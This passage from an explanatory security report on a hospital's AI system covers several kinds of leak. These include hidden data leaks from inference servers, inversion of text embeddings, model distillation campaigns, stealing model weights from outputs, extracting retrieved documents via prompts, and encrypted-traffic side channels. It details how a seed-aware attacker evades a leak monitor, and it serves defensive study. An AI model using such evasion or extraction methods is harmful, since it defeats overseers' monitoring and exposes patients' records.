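Suppose *q* is 0.2 and λ is 2.5. A suspicious answer triples the score, and any other answer halves it. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If an attack made half the answers suspicious, the score would typically pass 200 after about 26 answers.

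The monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a standard theorem, a score of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 on honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the risk that they set *q* too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. They average the scores for seven different thresholds so they don't have to guess in advance how an attacker will behave.

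The researchers tested the monitor on four models against two kinds of attacker. One kind doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the verifier expects or whether the top tokens at a position are nearly tied once the random numbers are added. The monitor caught this attacker in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms in the matching honest streams of 250 answers each.

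The other attacker knows the seed and changes tokens only in near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. This attacker is harder to catch when it sends less data. The table gives the attacker's rate in bits per token and the share of streams in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 answers.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007 bits) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
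| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The monitor missed nearly every attack on the bottom two models, both of which use a mixture of experts. Honest replays of these models disagreed on about 1.7% of tokens, three to four times as often as for the other two, and more often with wide gaps. This makes an attacker's changes harder to tell apart from ordinary disagreements. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models can't show whether the design itself is the cause. Our hospital would be in a better position if its model, like Llama's 70-billion-weight versions, doesn't use a mixture of experts, but it would still have to measure its own error rate.

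Rinberg and colleagues had labelled a token "dangerous" if the seed made it unlikely and the model also ranked it low before adding the random numbers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested this rule as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It flagged 98–100% of honest streams and none of the streams from the attacker without the seed. This attacker picks only tokens that the model ranks highly, so none of them count as dangerous. Honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token, and a rounding difference there sets off the alarm. The rule therefore makes a bad alarm, but Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed it as one. Their limit on how much data can get through uses the labels to set how many bits each token could carry, and it doesn't assume an alarm at the first dangerous token.

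The new monitor may perform worse in a busy data centre. The experiments processed one request at a time, which removes a major source of honest mismatches. The 1,000 streams for each test also reused the same 250 answers in different orders, so they are weak evidence about other prompts. The 1% guarantee holds only while the mix of prompts, the hardware and the software stay the same as when the provider measured *q*. After an update, a provider would have to measure *q* again at a time when it was sure that nobody had compromised the server.

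Keeping the seed from the attacker would help more than adjusting the alarm. A provider could choose the tokens on a separate, trusted machine, or release the random numbers one token at a time. Both add communication for every token the model writes. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker fully controlled the server.

The attackers' accomplices in these tests also needed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services, including Anthropic's main interface, don't provide. Withholding them would defeat the methods tested, but an attacker could switch to a slower method that needs only the text.

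### A key is much easier to leak than a model

The fastest rate that the monitor missed entirely was 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a model with a trillion weights would take about 38 trillion tokens, assuming the weights could be compressed to the 1.15 bits each that Brown and colleagues achieved on a much smaller model. Stealing a 256-bit data key would take only about 8,500 tokens.

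| What the attacker leaks | Size in bits | Tokens needed | Equivalent amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed trillion-weight model | 1.15 trillion | 38 trillion | Nearly six months of answers at 1 TB a day |
| The hospital's model, compressed as far | 80 billion | 2.7 trillion | About 220 years of the hospital's answers |
| A 50-character note about a patient | 400 | 13,000 | 20 pages |
| A data key | 256 | 8,500 | 13 pages |

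These figures assume 500 words per page and ten pages a day for each of the hospital's 5,000 users. One user could receive the whole key in a day and a half.

Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights and then needs only a small key to open it. The attacker might have stolen the backup on a disk months earlier, when the provider could reasonably have considered it safe because it was encrypted. The inference server handles a data key whenever it loads the weights, so an intruder there may be able to capture it. If the same key encrypts the backup, leaking the key's 32 bytes completes the theft, and an egress cap based on the size of the weights would not stop it.

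The monitor can detect an attack too late to protect the key. Against Qwen3-32B, the attacker without the seed hid an estimated 0.18 bits per token, and honest answers averaged about 450 tokens. Four answers of that length could carry a whole key, but the monitor took a median of nine to raise the alarm. By the same calculation, a key could also leak before the alarm on both mixture-of-experts models, though not on Llama-3.2-3B. The leak rates are theoretical, so a real attacker might need more answers. Holding each answer until the verifier had checked it would not help much, because the monitor needs several answers to distinguish an attack from noise.

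The hospital can make a leaked key less useful by encrypting its backups with different data keys from the copy its inference server loads. It should also wrap the backups' data keys with a separate key that the inference server has no permission to use. Otherwise, an intruder on that server could ask the KMS to unwrap a backup's data key and then leak that too. With separate keys, a key leaked from the server would open only the serving copy, so the thief would need to have stolen that file.

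## Why are embeddings and adapters harder to confine than a large model's weights?

Embeddings and adapters are small enough to transfer quickly over a connection that would take weeks to transfer a large model. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model turns a passage into 1,536 numbers. At four bytes each, these take up about 6 kilobytes, so a million embeddings need 6.1 gigabytes. An adapter for the hospital's model might have 100 million numbers at two bytes each, or 200 megabytes. LoRA produces roughly 100 million numbers when it adapts every main table in a 70-billion-weight Llama model at the width used earlier.

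| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 Mbit/s | At 36 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-weight model | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 14 years |
| The hospital's full model | 140 GB | 31 hours | 1 year |
| A million embeddings | 6.1 GB | 82 minutes | 16 days |
| The hospital's adapter | 200 MB | 2.7 minutes | 12 hours |
| One embedding | 6 KB | 5 milliseconds | 1.4 seconds |

A cap on outbound traffic can't solve this. The cap would have to allow the hospital's answers, which average 14 kbit/s, and at that rate a thief could copy the adapter in 32 hours. A thief also doesn't need the whole index, because a single embedding may describe one patient's psychiatric history, whereas half of a model's weights are of little use. The hospital should therefore set its alarms on the number of records an account reads rather than the number of bytes, which may look harmless.

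An embedding is usually larger than the passage it came from, since 100 tokens of English take up only about 500 bytes. A thief who can reach both the embedding and the text will take the text. Embeddings matter most where someone has stored them without the text, for example with an outside search company, believing they are anonymous.

### Turning an embedding back into text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed how wrong that belief can be. They trained a language model on 5 million Wikipedia passages paired with their embeddings. Their tool, Vec2Text, then works in rounds:

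1. It guesses a text from the stolen embedding.
2. It embeds the guess with the same embedding model.
3. It uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess.
4. It repeats this, keeping the guesses whose embeddings are closest to the target.

The tool's first guess almost never matched a 32-token passage exactly. After 50 rounds, 41% of guesses matched exactly, or 92% when the tool pursued several candidates at once. Embedding 5 million short documents through OpenAI to create the training data cost about $35 at the time.

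Longer passages are much harder to recover from embeddings. On embeddings from an OpenAI model, Vec2Text exactly recovered 61% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those of about 81 tokens, although it still got most of their words right. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results and found that the tool also works badly on texts of a different length from those it trained on. A version built for 128-token passages recovered only 5% of 32-token ones. However, the same version recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, so a password pasted into a patient's notes is also at risk.

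Text can still be recovered from the embeddings of newer models. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* reports that the Vec2Text attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from a Mistral model. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five GPUs. But the prompts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and many probably used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can partly guess.

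The evidence on real clinical notes conflicts. Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of patients' full names from embeddings of intensive-care notes to which other researchers had added fake names. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) recovered almost nothing from notes in the same collection, but did recover half the surnames from synthetic records. Morris and colleagues' test was easier in at least one respect, because they cut every note to the 32 tokens that suited their tool. The hospital's longer passages are probably safer than its short ones, such as a line in an allergy list, but it shouldn't rely on a thief using a badly matched tool.

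### Attacks that need less access

Vec2Text needs a large set of texts paired with embeddings from the victim's model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave it only 1,000 pairs in *Zero2Text*, and it failed almost completely. Their attack needs no training and no pairs in advance. A language model proposes the next word, and the attacker's own embedding model estimates which proposals bring the text's embedding closer to the target. As the text grows, the attack corrects those estimates with a limited number of queries to the victim's embedding model.

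Zero2Text sent an average of 2,180 short queries per text. On medical abstracts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, it scored 26 out of 100 for matching the original words in the right order, compared with 14 for the best earlier method in the test. A score of 26 is enough to reveal a subject and some names. Given a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, it wrote a different sentence about BACnet in building automation.

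The attacker has to know which embedding model to query, so keeping that choice secret would block this attack unless the attacker can work out the model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) found that an outsider can sometimes do so just by seeing which documents a search returns. The outsider sends odd queries and compares the results with those of each candidate model. This works only if the documents are public and the right model is among the candidates. The hospital's patient records aren't public, but the method could work on an index of published treatment guidelines built with the same model.

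*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to translate embeddings from an unknown model's space into a known model's space without paired data or access to the victim's model. Different embedding models give the same text different numbers, but they arrange meanings in a similar pattern, like two maps of a city drawn at different angles. The researchers trained one network to translate the embeddings and another to tell the translations from genuine embeddings. They also required an embedding translated into the known space and back to end near where it started.

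When an embedding of ordinary text was translated, the closest of about 8,000 candidates was the correct one 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Patient records were harder to match, with a range of 1–60% for models built on different base networks. The researchers also guessed each patient's conditions from a list of 2,673 descriptions. Across those same pairs, their ten best guesses included at least one correct condition for 9–36% of patients.

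They then applied a general inversion method to translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For the worst-affected pair of models, a language model used as a judge rated the output as revealing some information for about 80% of the emails. This measure is loose. One output counted as a success was "future transactions may await John G", for an email to John about trades. The method also needs a lot of stolen data. In one test it found the correct match 92% of the time with a million embeddings from the unknown model, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. The hospital group's index would be large enough for this attack, but a small clinic's might not be.

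### What does a customer-managed key protect in a search index?

A customer-managed key protects the index's files on disk and in backups, but the search service has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them. Ordinary encryption turns two nearly identical embeddings into unrelated strings of bytes, so the service can't use the encrypted versions to find passages close to a nurse's question. Most large indexes link each embedding to its nearest neighbours and search by following those links, comparing decrypted embeddings at each step.

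The key therefore protects the index from someone who steals a disk, but not from an intruder on the search server or an employee with permission to export the index. Running the search in hardware-protected memory reduces this exposure. In the tests described earlier, protecting a complete search-and-answer system this way slowed it by about 7%.

A less obvious weakness is that embeddings can remain in a database after their records are deleted. Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 Wikipedia records into ChromaDB, a vector database, and deleted 500 of them through its normal interface. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers read all 500 embeddings from the index file. Databases often keep deleted embeddings because removing them would break the links that searches follow. A hospital could therefore tell a patient in good faith that it had deleted her record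 while an embedding of it remained in its backups.

The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when somebody deletes the records. Destroying the key for 500 records took 2.5 milliseconds, and their attack then recovered nothing. This works only if no copy of the key survives. They found that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key readable on the disk, so the key belongs in a KMS or a hardware security module.

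### Noise, secret transformations and encrypted search

Other defences try to make embeddings less revealing while keeping them useful for search. The simplest is to add a little random noise. Morris and colleagues found a level of noise that reduced search quality by only 2% but cut Vec2Text's score for matching runs of words to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues saw the same trend, and got a similar benefit more easily by rounding each number to one byte. Rounding cut the score by 24–68% on five collections of documents and reduced search quality by no more than 2%.

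Both tests used inversion tools trained on clean embeddings, but a serious attacker could train a new tool on noisy or rounded ones. Rounding also shrinks the index to a quarter of its size, so a thief could copy a million embeddings at 10 Mbit/s in 20 minutes instead of 82. When a formal privacy rule set the noise, Zero2Text, which adapts to each target, lost about a tenth of its score at a moderate setting and nearly half at the strictest one. Plain random noise cut the score by about 62%. Kim and colleagues conclude that such defences fail, but they didn't report how the heavier noise would affect search, so their results don't show whether the added protection would justify any loss in search quality.

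Differential privacy gives noise a formal guarantee. A random procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of results *S*:

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

A small ε means that the result would be nearly as likely whatever that one record contained. δ is a tiny allowance for failure. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) reports that adding enough noise to embeddings to achieve ε = 1 reduced search quality to at most 0.011, where 1 is perfect. The only noisy versions that searched well enough had ε = 32,768, which provides no meaningful guarantee because it allows a probability to change by a factor of e^32,768. An attacker could match at least 99.5% of those embeddings to the originals.

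Secret transformations of embeddings can leave search quality intact. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number doesn't protect them, however. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling every embedding back to the same length. A secret rotation is better because it changes all the numbers but keeps the angles between embeddings, which a search compares. But Kurilenko recovered such a rotation from known pairs of texts and transformed embeddings, using about half as many pairs as there are numbers in an embedding, or about 384 pairs for an embedding of 768 numbers. A doctor who knows which notes she wrote could supply some of these pairs.

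Kurilenko's own design, SHARD, divides the index into groups and gives each a separate secret rotation, so that known pairs from one group reveal less about the others. An inversion tool's score for recovering words fell from 0.665 to 0.242 without the key. But SHARD leaves a small part of each embedding unrotated to guide the search, and when that part was larger, eight known pairs restored much of the lost score. Kurilenko presents the design as a trade-off and doesn't claim that it keeps documents private.

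*Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports a larger reduction, from 52 to below 3 on a 100-point scale for matching runs of words, while searches found about 1% fewer relevant documents. Its method transforms the user's query before sending it. According to Kurilenko, this leaves the stored documents unprotected.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted numbers, can be accurate enough for search, and in Kurilenko's tests it never changed the top result. Only the final ranking of a short list was encrypted. This hid the query and the scores from the server, but not which documents were being ranked, and the server still held the transformed documents. Packing the data more tightly cut uploads by 74–87% but made a typical search 14–26% slower than the unpacked version. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) describes a design that retrieves documents under encryption. It reconstructed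 the documents perfectly in the paper's tests, but with "substantial computational overhead" compared with ordinary search.

| Defence | Cost to search | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Light noise or rounding | Up to about 2% of quality | An adaptive attack, or a tool retrained on the altered embeddings |
| Noise with ε = 1 | Nearly all of its quality | No need, since the index is useless to everyone |
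| One secret rotation | None from the rotation itself | A few hundred known pairs |
| Encrypted ranking | Extra computing and traffic | A copy of the stored documents, which stay readable |
| Protected hardware | About 7% of speed | Physical access, or a flaw in the approved software |

For the hospital, the most practical of these is protected hardware, combined with tight limits on who can export the index. Rounding has almost no downside and may stop a thief who makes little effort, but the hospital shouldn't rely on it.

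### What can a thief learn from an adapter?

Even a small adapter can be large enough to hold patients' records. The radiation oncology team described at the start trained on 14,479 letters. If each had 3,000 characters, together they would take up about 43 megabytes, less than a quarter the size of the hospital's adapter. Training doesn't simply copy text into the adapter, but there is plenty of room for fragments.

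The Yale study showed that fine-tuned models retain such fragments. With the longest prompts, fine-tuning raised the share of outputs that repeated training text to 21 percentage points above the share due to the same model's ordinary boilerplate.

Someone who steals the adapter has a large advantage over someone who can only query the hospital's system. The thief can run the comparison described earlier between the adapted model and the public base model, using exact word probabilities even if the hospital's system returns only text. The thief can also query the model on their own machine without query limits, logging or answer filters.

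The hospital also can't delete one patient's data from an adapter the way it can delete a row from a database. To be sure that the patient's record has no influence, it has to retrain the adapter without that record. It should keep few old versions, encrypt each under its own data key and destroy the keys of versions it no longer needs.

### What differential privacy costs in training

Differential privacy can limit what an adapter learns from any one record, and the limit still holds after somebody steals the file. The usual method changes each training step. Training normally averages the adjustments that a batch of records suggests for the adapter's numbers. The private version first shortens any record's adjustment *g*ᵢ that is longer than a limit *C*, then adds random noise to the sum. With *B* records in the batch, the adapter changes in the direction of:

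(1/*B*) × (Σ clip(*g*ᵢ, *C*) + noise)

The amount of noise depends on *C* and the chosen ε and doesn't shrink with the batch, so it distorts the average of 100 records ten times as much as the average of 1,000. A large hospital group can therefore get a useful private adapter more easily than a small clinic can. Shortening the adjustments mostly affects unusual records, so the model may learn less about rare diseases, even though patients with those diseases are the ones whose records a model is most likely to expose. The method also takes more memory and time because it calculates each record's adjustment separately, but the increase is much smaller for an adapter than for a full set of weights.

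The choice of ε determines how much protection the hospital gets. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, access to an adapter trained with ε = 1 could raise that estimate to at most 23%, while ε = 8 would allow it to reach 99.7%. These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn less, but a supplier that advertises differential privacy without stating ε guarantees very little.

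The hospital should also ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single letters and a patient has 20 of them, the ε for that patient can be 20 times as high. At ε = 1 per letter, the factor e^ε grows from 2.7 to 485 million. Treating all of a patient's letters as one record avoids this increase but requires more noise for the same ε. Private training does not protect the search index, from which the system quotes passages word for word.

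### Is an embedding or an adapter personal data?

European regulators decide whether data is anonymous by asking what somebody could realistically find out from it, whether or not it has a technical name such as "embedding". For models, the EDPB's 2024 opinion requires authorities to judge each claim of anonymity separately, testing whether personal data could be extracted from the model or obtained through queries. The test takes into account all the means that somebody is "reasonably likely" to use. An adapter trained on patients' letters would have difficulty passing because the base model is public and the extraction methods are well known. The hospital's best evidence would be strong differential privacy for each patient, backed by failed attempts at extraction.

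The EU's Court of Justice ruled that whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (Chiara, 2025) analyses the judgment of 4 September 2025 in a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the ruling means such data might not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people.

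The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board adopted for public consultation in July, follow the same approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that one dataset can therefore be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The hospital has the original records, so the index remains personal data for the hospital, whatever an outside company can do with it.

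The law firm William Fry describes two of the draft's criteria that matter for embeddings: nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in a different dataset, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference. Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis but isn't automatically personal. Embeddings would often fail both criteria. Kurilenko matched at least 99.96% of the records shared by two differently keyed versions of a SHARD index, and Jha and colleagues inferred diseases from embeddings alone.

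The legal definition could still change. In its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed rewriting it to reflect the court's ruling. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor expressed "marked unease" about the proposal, according to the National Law Review. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data. The final text depends on negotiations that were still to come.

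### Sending an index or adapter abroad

The hospital might want an American company to host its search index and send only the embeddings, keeping the text in Europe. It could argue that the embeddings are anonymous for that company. The argument is weak if the company knows which embedding model produced them, because it can query the model and try to recover the text. Hiding the model's name helps less than it did in 2023, because Jha and colleagues' method works without the name, and a million embeddings are more than enough for it. The hospital should assume that it is transferring personal data and needs a legal basis for the transfer, as it would for the records themselves.

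As with the records, encrypting the index under a key that stays in Europe works for a backup but not for hosted search, because the host needs readable embeddings. A secret rotation protects the embeddings less than encryption but more than leaving them readable. It might support a claim of anonymity while the host has no known pairs, but a few hundred leaked pairs would undermine that claim for every patient in the index, and the hospital couldn't recall the copy.

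The same reasoning applies to an adapter that the hospital lends to a partner in Virginia. The partner needs the readable adapter to run it and can download the base model, so it could search the adapter for patients' records. At 200 megabytes, the adapter can also cross the border in an ordinary file transfer without anyone recognizing it as an export of medical data. The hospital should require approval for every copy of an adapter that leaves its model store.

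## What can be learned from the answers a model is allowed to send?

Encryption keys and egress rules can't stop a leak through a permitted answer. When a nurse asks our hospital's system a question, the server decrypts whatever it needs and sends the answer to her browser over a connection the hospital allows. She reads it in plain text and can keep it. Someone who only asks questions can copy some of a model's abilities, sometimes work out a few of its weights, and read any records that the answers repeat. Unlike the hidden messages described earlier, these leaks don't require a compromised server.

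### Training another model on the answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

−Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, and P is the probability the student assigns to that token. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different design.

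Some services also return the probabilities of tokens the teacher didn't pick, which lets the student learn more from each answer. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how to reach an answer.

A cap on outbound traffic is of little use here. On the busiest day of the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, the attackers had nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 15 gigabytes of text, or 1.5% of the terabyte a day estimated earlier for OpenAI.

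Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

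OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. OpenAI accused Chinese companies early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter of using almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

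Anthropic published much higher figures in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
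| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The totals cover different periods, so the table doesn't show which company worked fastest. Alibaba's two totals overlap, so adding them would count some activity twice. Anthropic also named SenseTime, which bought saved conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax, which it said had set up a resale service through a shell company.

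### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also described a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and said that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money.

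Some details in the warning are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list.

They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support this. Anthropic found only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. In July, before either September report came out, researchers objected that there was no evidence of distillation in Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US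 claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The Chinese government rejected the warning the next day. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength". Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. They also reported that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

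The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic and the American agencies accept that it is legitimate in itself, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Outsiders can't check the totals because they come from Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in limiting competition from cheaper models. It is unclear how much the copied answers improved any particular Chinese model, though Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

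### When a provider forwards its customers' prompts

In its September report, Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, which matters to anyone who sends data to a hosted model. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another, working with data from a Russian defence agency, exposed live passwords for a government database.

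According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude to create training data. The conversations included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, and many had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe.

A hospital that sent its prompts to such a provider would have seen no sign that its patients' data had reached a second company in another country. Its proxy would have recorded an approved destination, and its KMS log would have shown only the provider's usual key requests. The hospital therefore needs a contract that names every company allowed to process its prompts and bans using those prompts to train any model, including another company's.

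### Calculating part of a model from its outputs

In 2024, researchers showed that customers could also recover some of a commercial model's exact weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token it could write next:

ℓ = *Wh*

The model's internal state, *h*, is a list of *d* numbers. The last layer's table of weights, *W*, has one row per token in the vocabulary and *d* columns. Multiplying *W* by *h* gives ℓ, a list with one score per token. A vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens while *d* is only 1,024, so the 50,000 scores can't vary independently.

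An example shows how this reveals information about the weights. Suppose a model has a three-token vocabulary and *d* = 2, and two prompts produce the scores (3, 1, 7) and (2, 5, 9). In both lists, the third score is twice the first plus the second. Every later list will follow this rule because it comes from *W*.

For a real model, an attacker collects more than *d* lists of scores and puts them side by side in a table. The number of independent columns in that table stops rising at *d*, which reveals the width of the model. A standard factorisation then recovers *W*, except for an unknown invertible table *G*. The attacker can't tell *W* from *WG* because the outputs are identical:

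*Wh* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*)

Commercial services didn't return the full list of scores, but OpenAI's showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers combined these two features to work out the remaining scores. They recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000.

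OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI, for example, stopped including customers' adjustments in the probabilities it returned. This inconvenienced developers who had used adjustments and probabilities together, such as to have the model choose from a fixed list of labels and report its confidence in each.

The attack exposes only the last layer, which is a small part of a large model. In a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, that layer has about 1 billion, or 1.5%. The same algebra doesn't work on earlier layers, which include steps that aren't simple multiplication. If our hospital's adapter leaves the last layer unchanged, as LoRA adapters usually do, the attack reveals nothing new about the hospital's model, because anyone can already download that layer.

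### Answers that repeat patients' records

Answers that disclose the hospital's records are a much greater risk to it. A user can ask the model to repeat the passages that the search added to the prompt. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tried this on 25 customised versions of ChatGPT whose creators had uploaded documents. All 25 leaked some of that text within two queries.

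With 100 queries, the researchers extracted 41% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a collection of 1.57 million words. The 3% was more text, about 47,000 words compared with 32,000. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a large index, and a curious employee usually wants one particular patient's file.

The fine-tuned weights are a second source of records. The Yale study showed that such a model can continue a patient's letter from memorized text when a user supplies the beginning. The hospital can't apply the access permissions on a patient's records to the memorized text because every user gets answers from the same weights.

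Answers can also disclose a diagnosis without naming a patient or quoting a record. Suppose a clerk may see statistics but not individual files. He asks how many patients on a ward have HIV, and the system answers seven. He then asks for the number excluding the patient in bed 12, and it answers six. Together, the answers reveal that the patient in bed 12 has HIV. The hospital could refuse statistics on small groups, but the clerk could still subtract two large totals that differ by one patient. The hospital therefore also has to limit overlapping questions or add noise to the totals.

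### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone who can't read an answer may still be able to guess its subject from the size and timing of the encrypted packets. Chat services usually send each word or group of words as soon as the model writes it. Encryption hides the letters but not how many there are, so a packet carrying "stable" can be three bytes longer than one carrying "and". An internet provider, a government or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network can record the packets' sizes and timing without breaking the encryption.

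In November 2025, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft published *Whisper Leak*, which tested whether an observer could identify conversations on a chosen topic from packet sizes and timing alone. They trained classifiers to separate questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated questions. Across 28 commercial models, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations a classifier finds with how many of the conversations it flags are actually on the topic.

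That score doesn't show how well the attack would work on a real network, where few conversations are about the chosen topic. If only one conversation in 10,000 is about it, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for each correct one. The researchers also estimated the results at that ratio. For many of the models, every alarm was correct and the classifier found 5–20% of the target conversations. An observer at a hospital could use the same method to look for questions about abortion or HIV. However, the classifier would need examples from the same model, and the researchers mainly tested one topic.

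Techniques that speed up a model can reveal more to an observer. In speculative decoding, the server guesses several tokens at once and keeps the correct guesses, so the amount of text it sends at each step depends on how predictable the answer is. *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, by Wei and colleagues, reports that an observer could identify, with over 75% accuracy, which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Accuracy fell for some systems when the model's word choices were more random. Picking from 50 known prompts is far easier than working out an unknown one.

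*Whisper Leak* tested three fixes: adding random padding to packets, sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets. Each reduced the attack's success, but none stopped it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to their streamed answers. The added text uses more bandwidth, while grouping tokens makes the answer appear in bursts.

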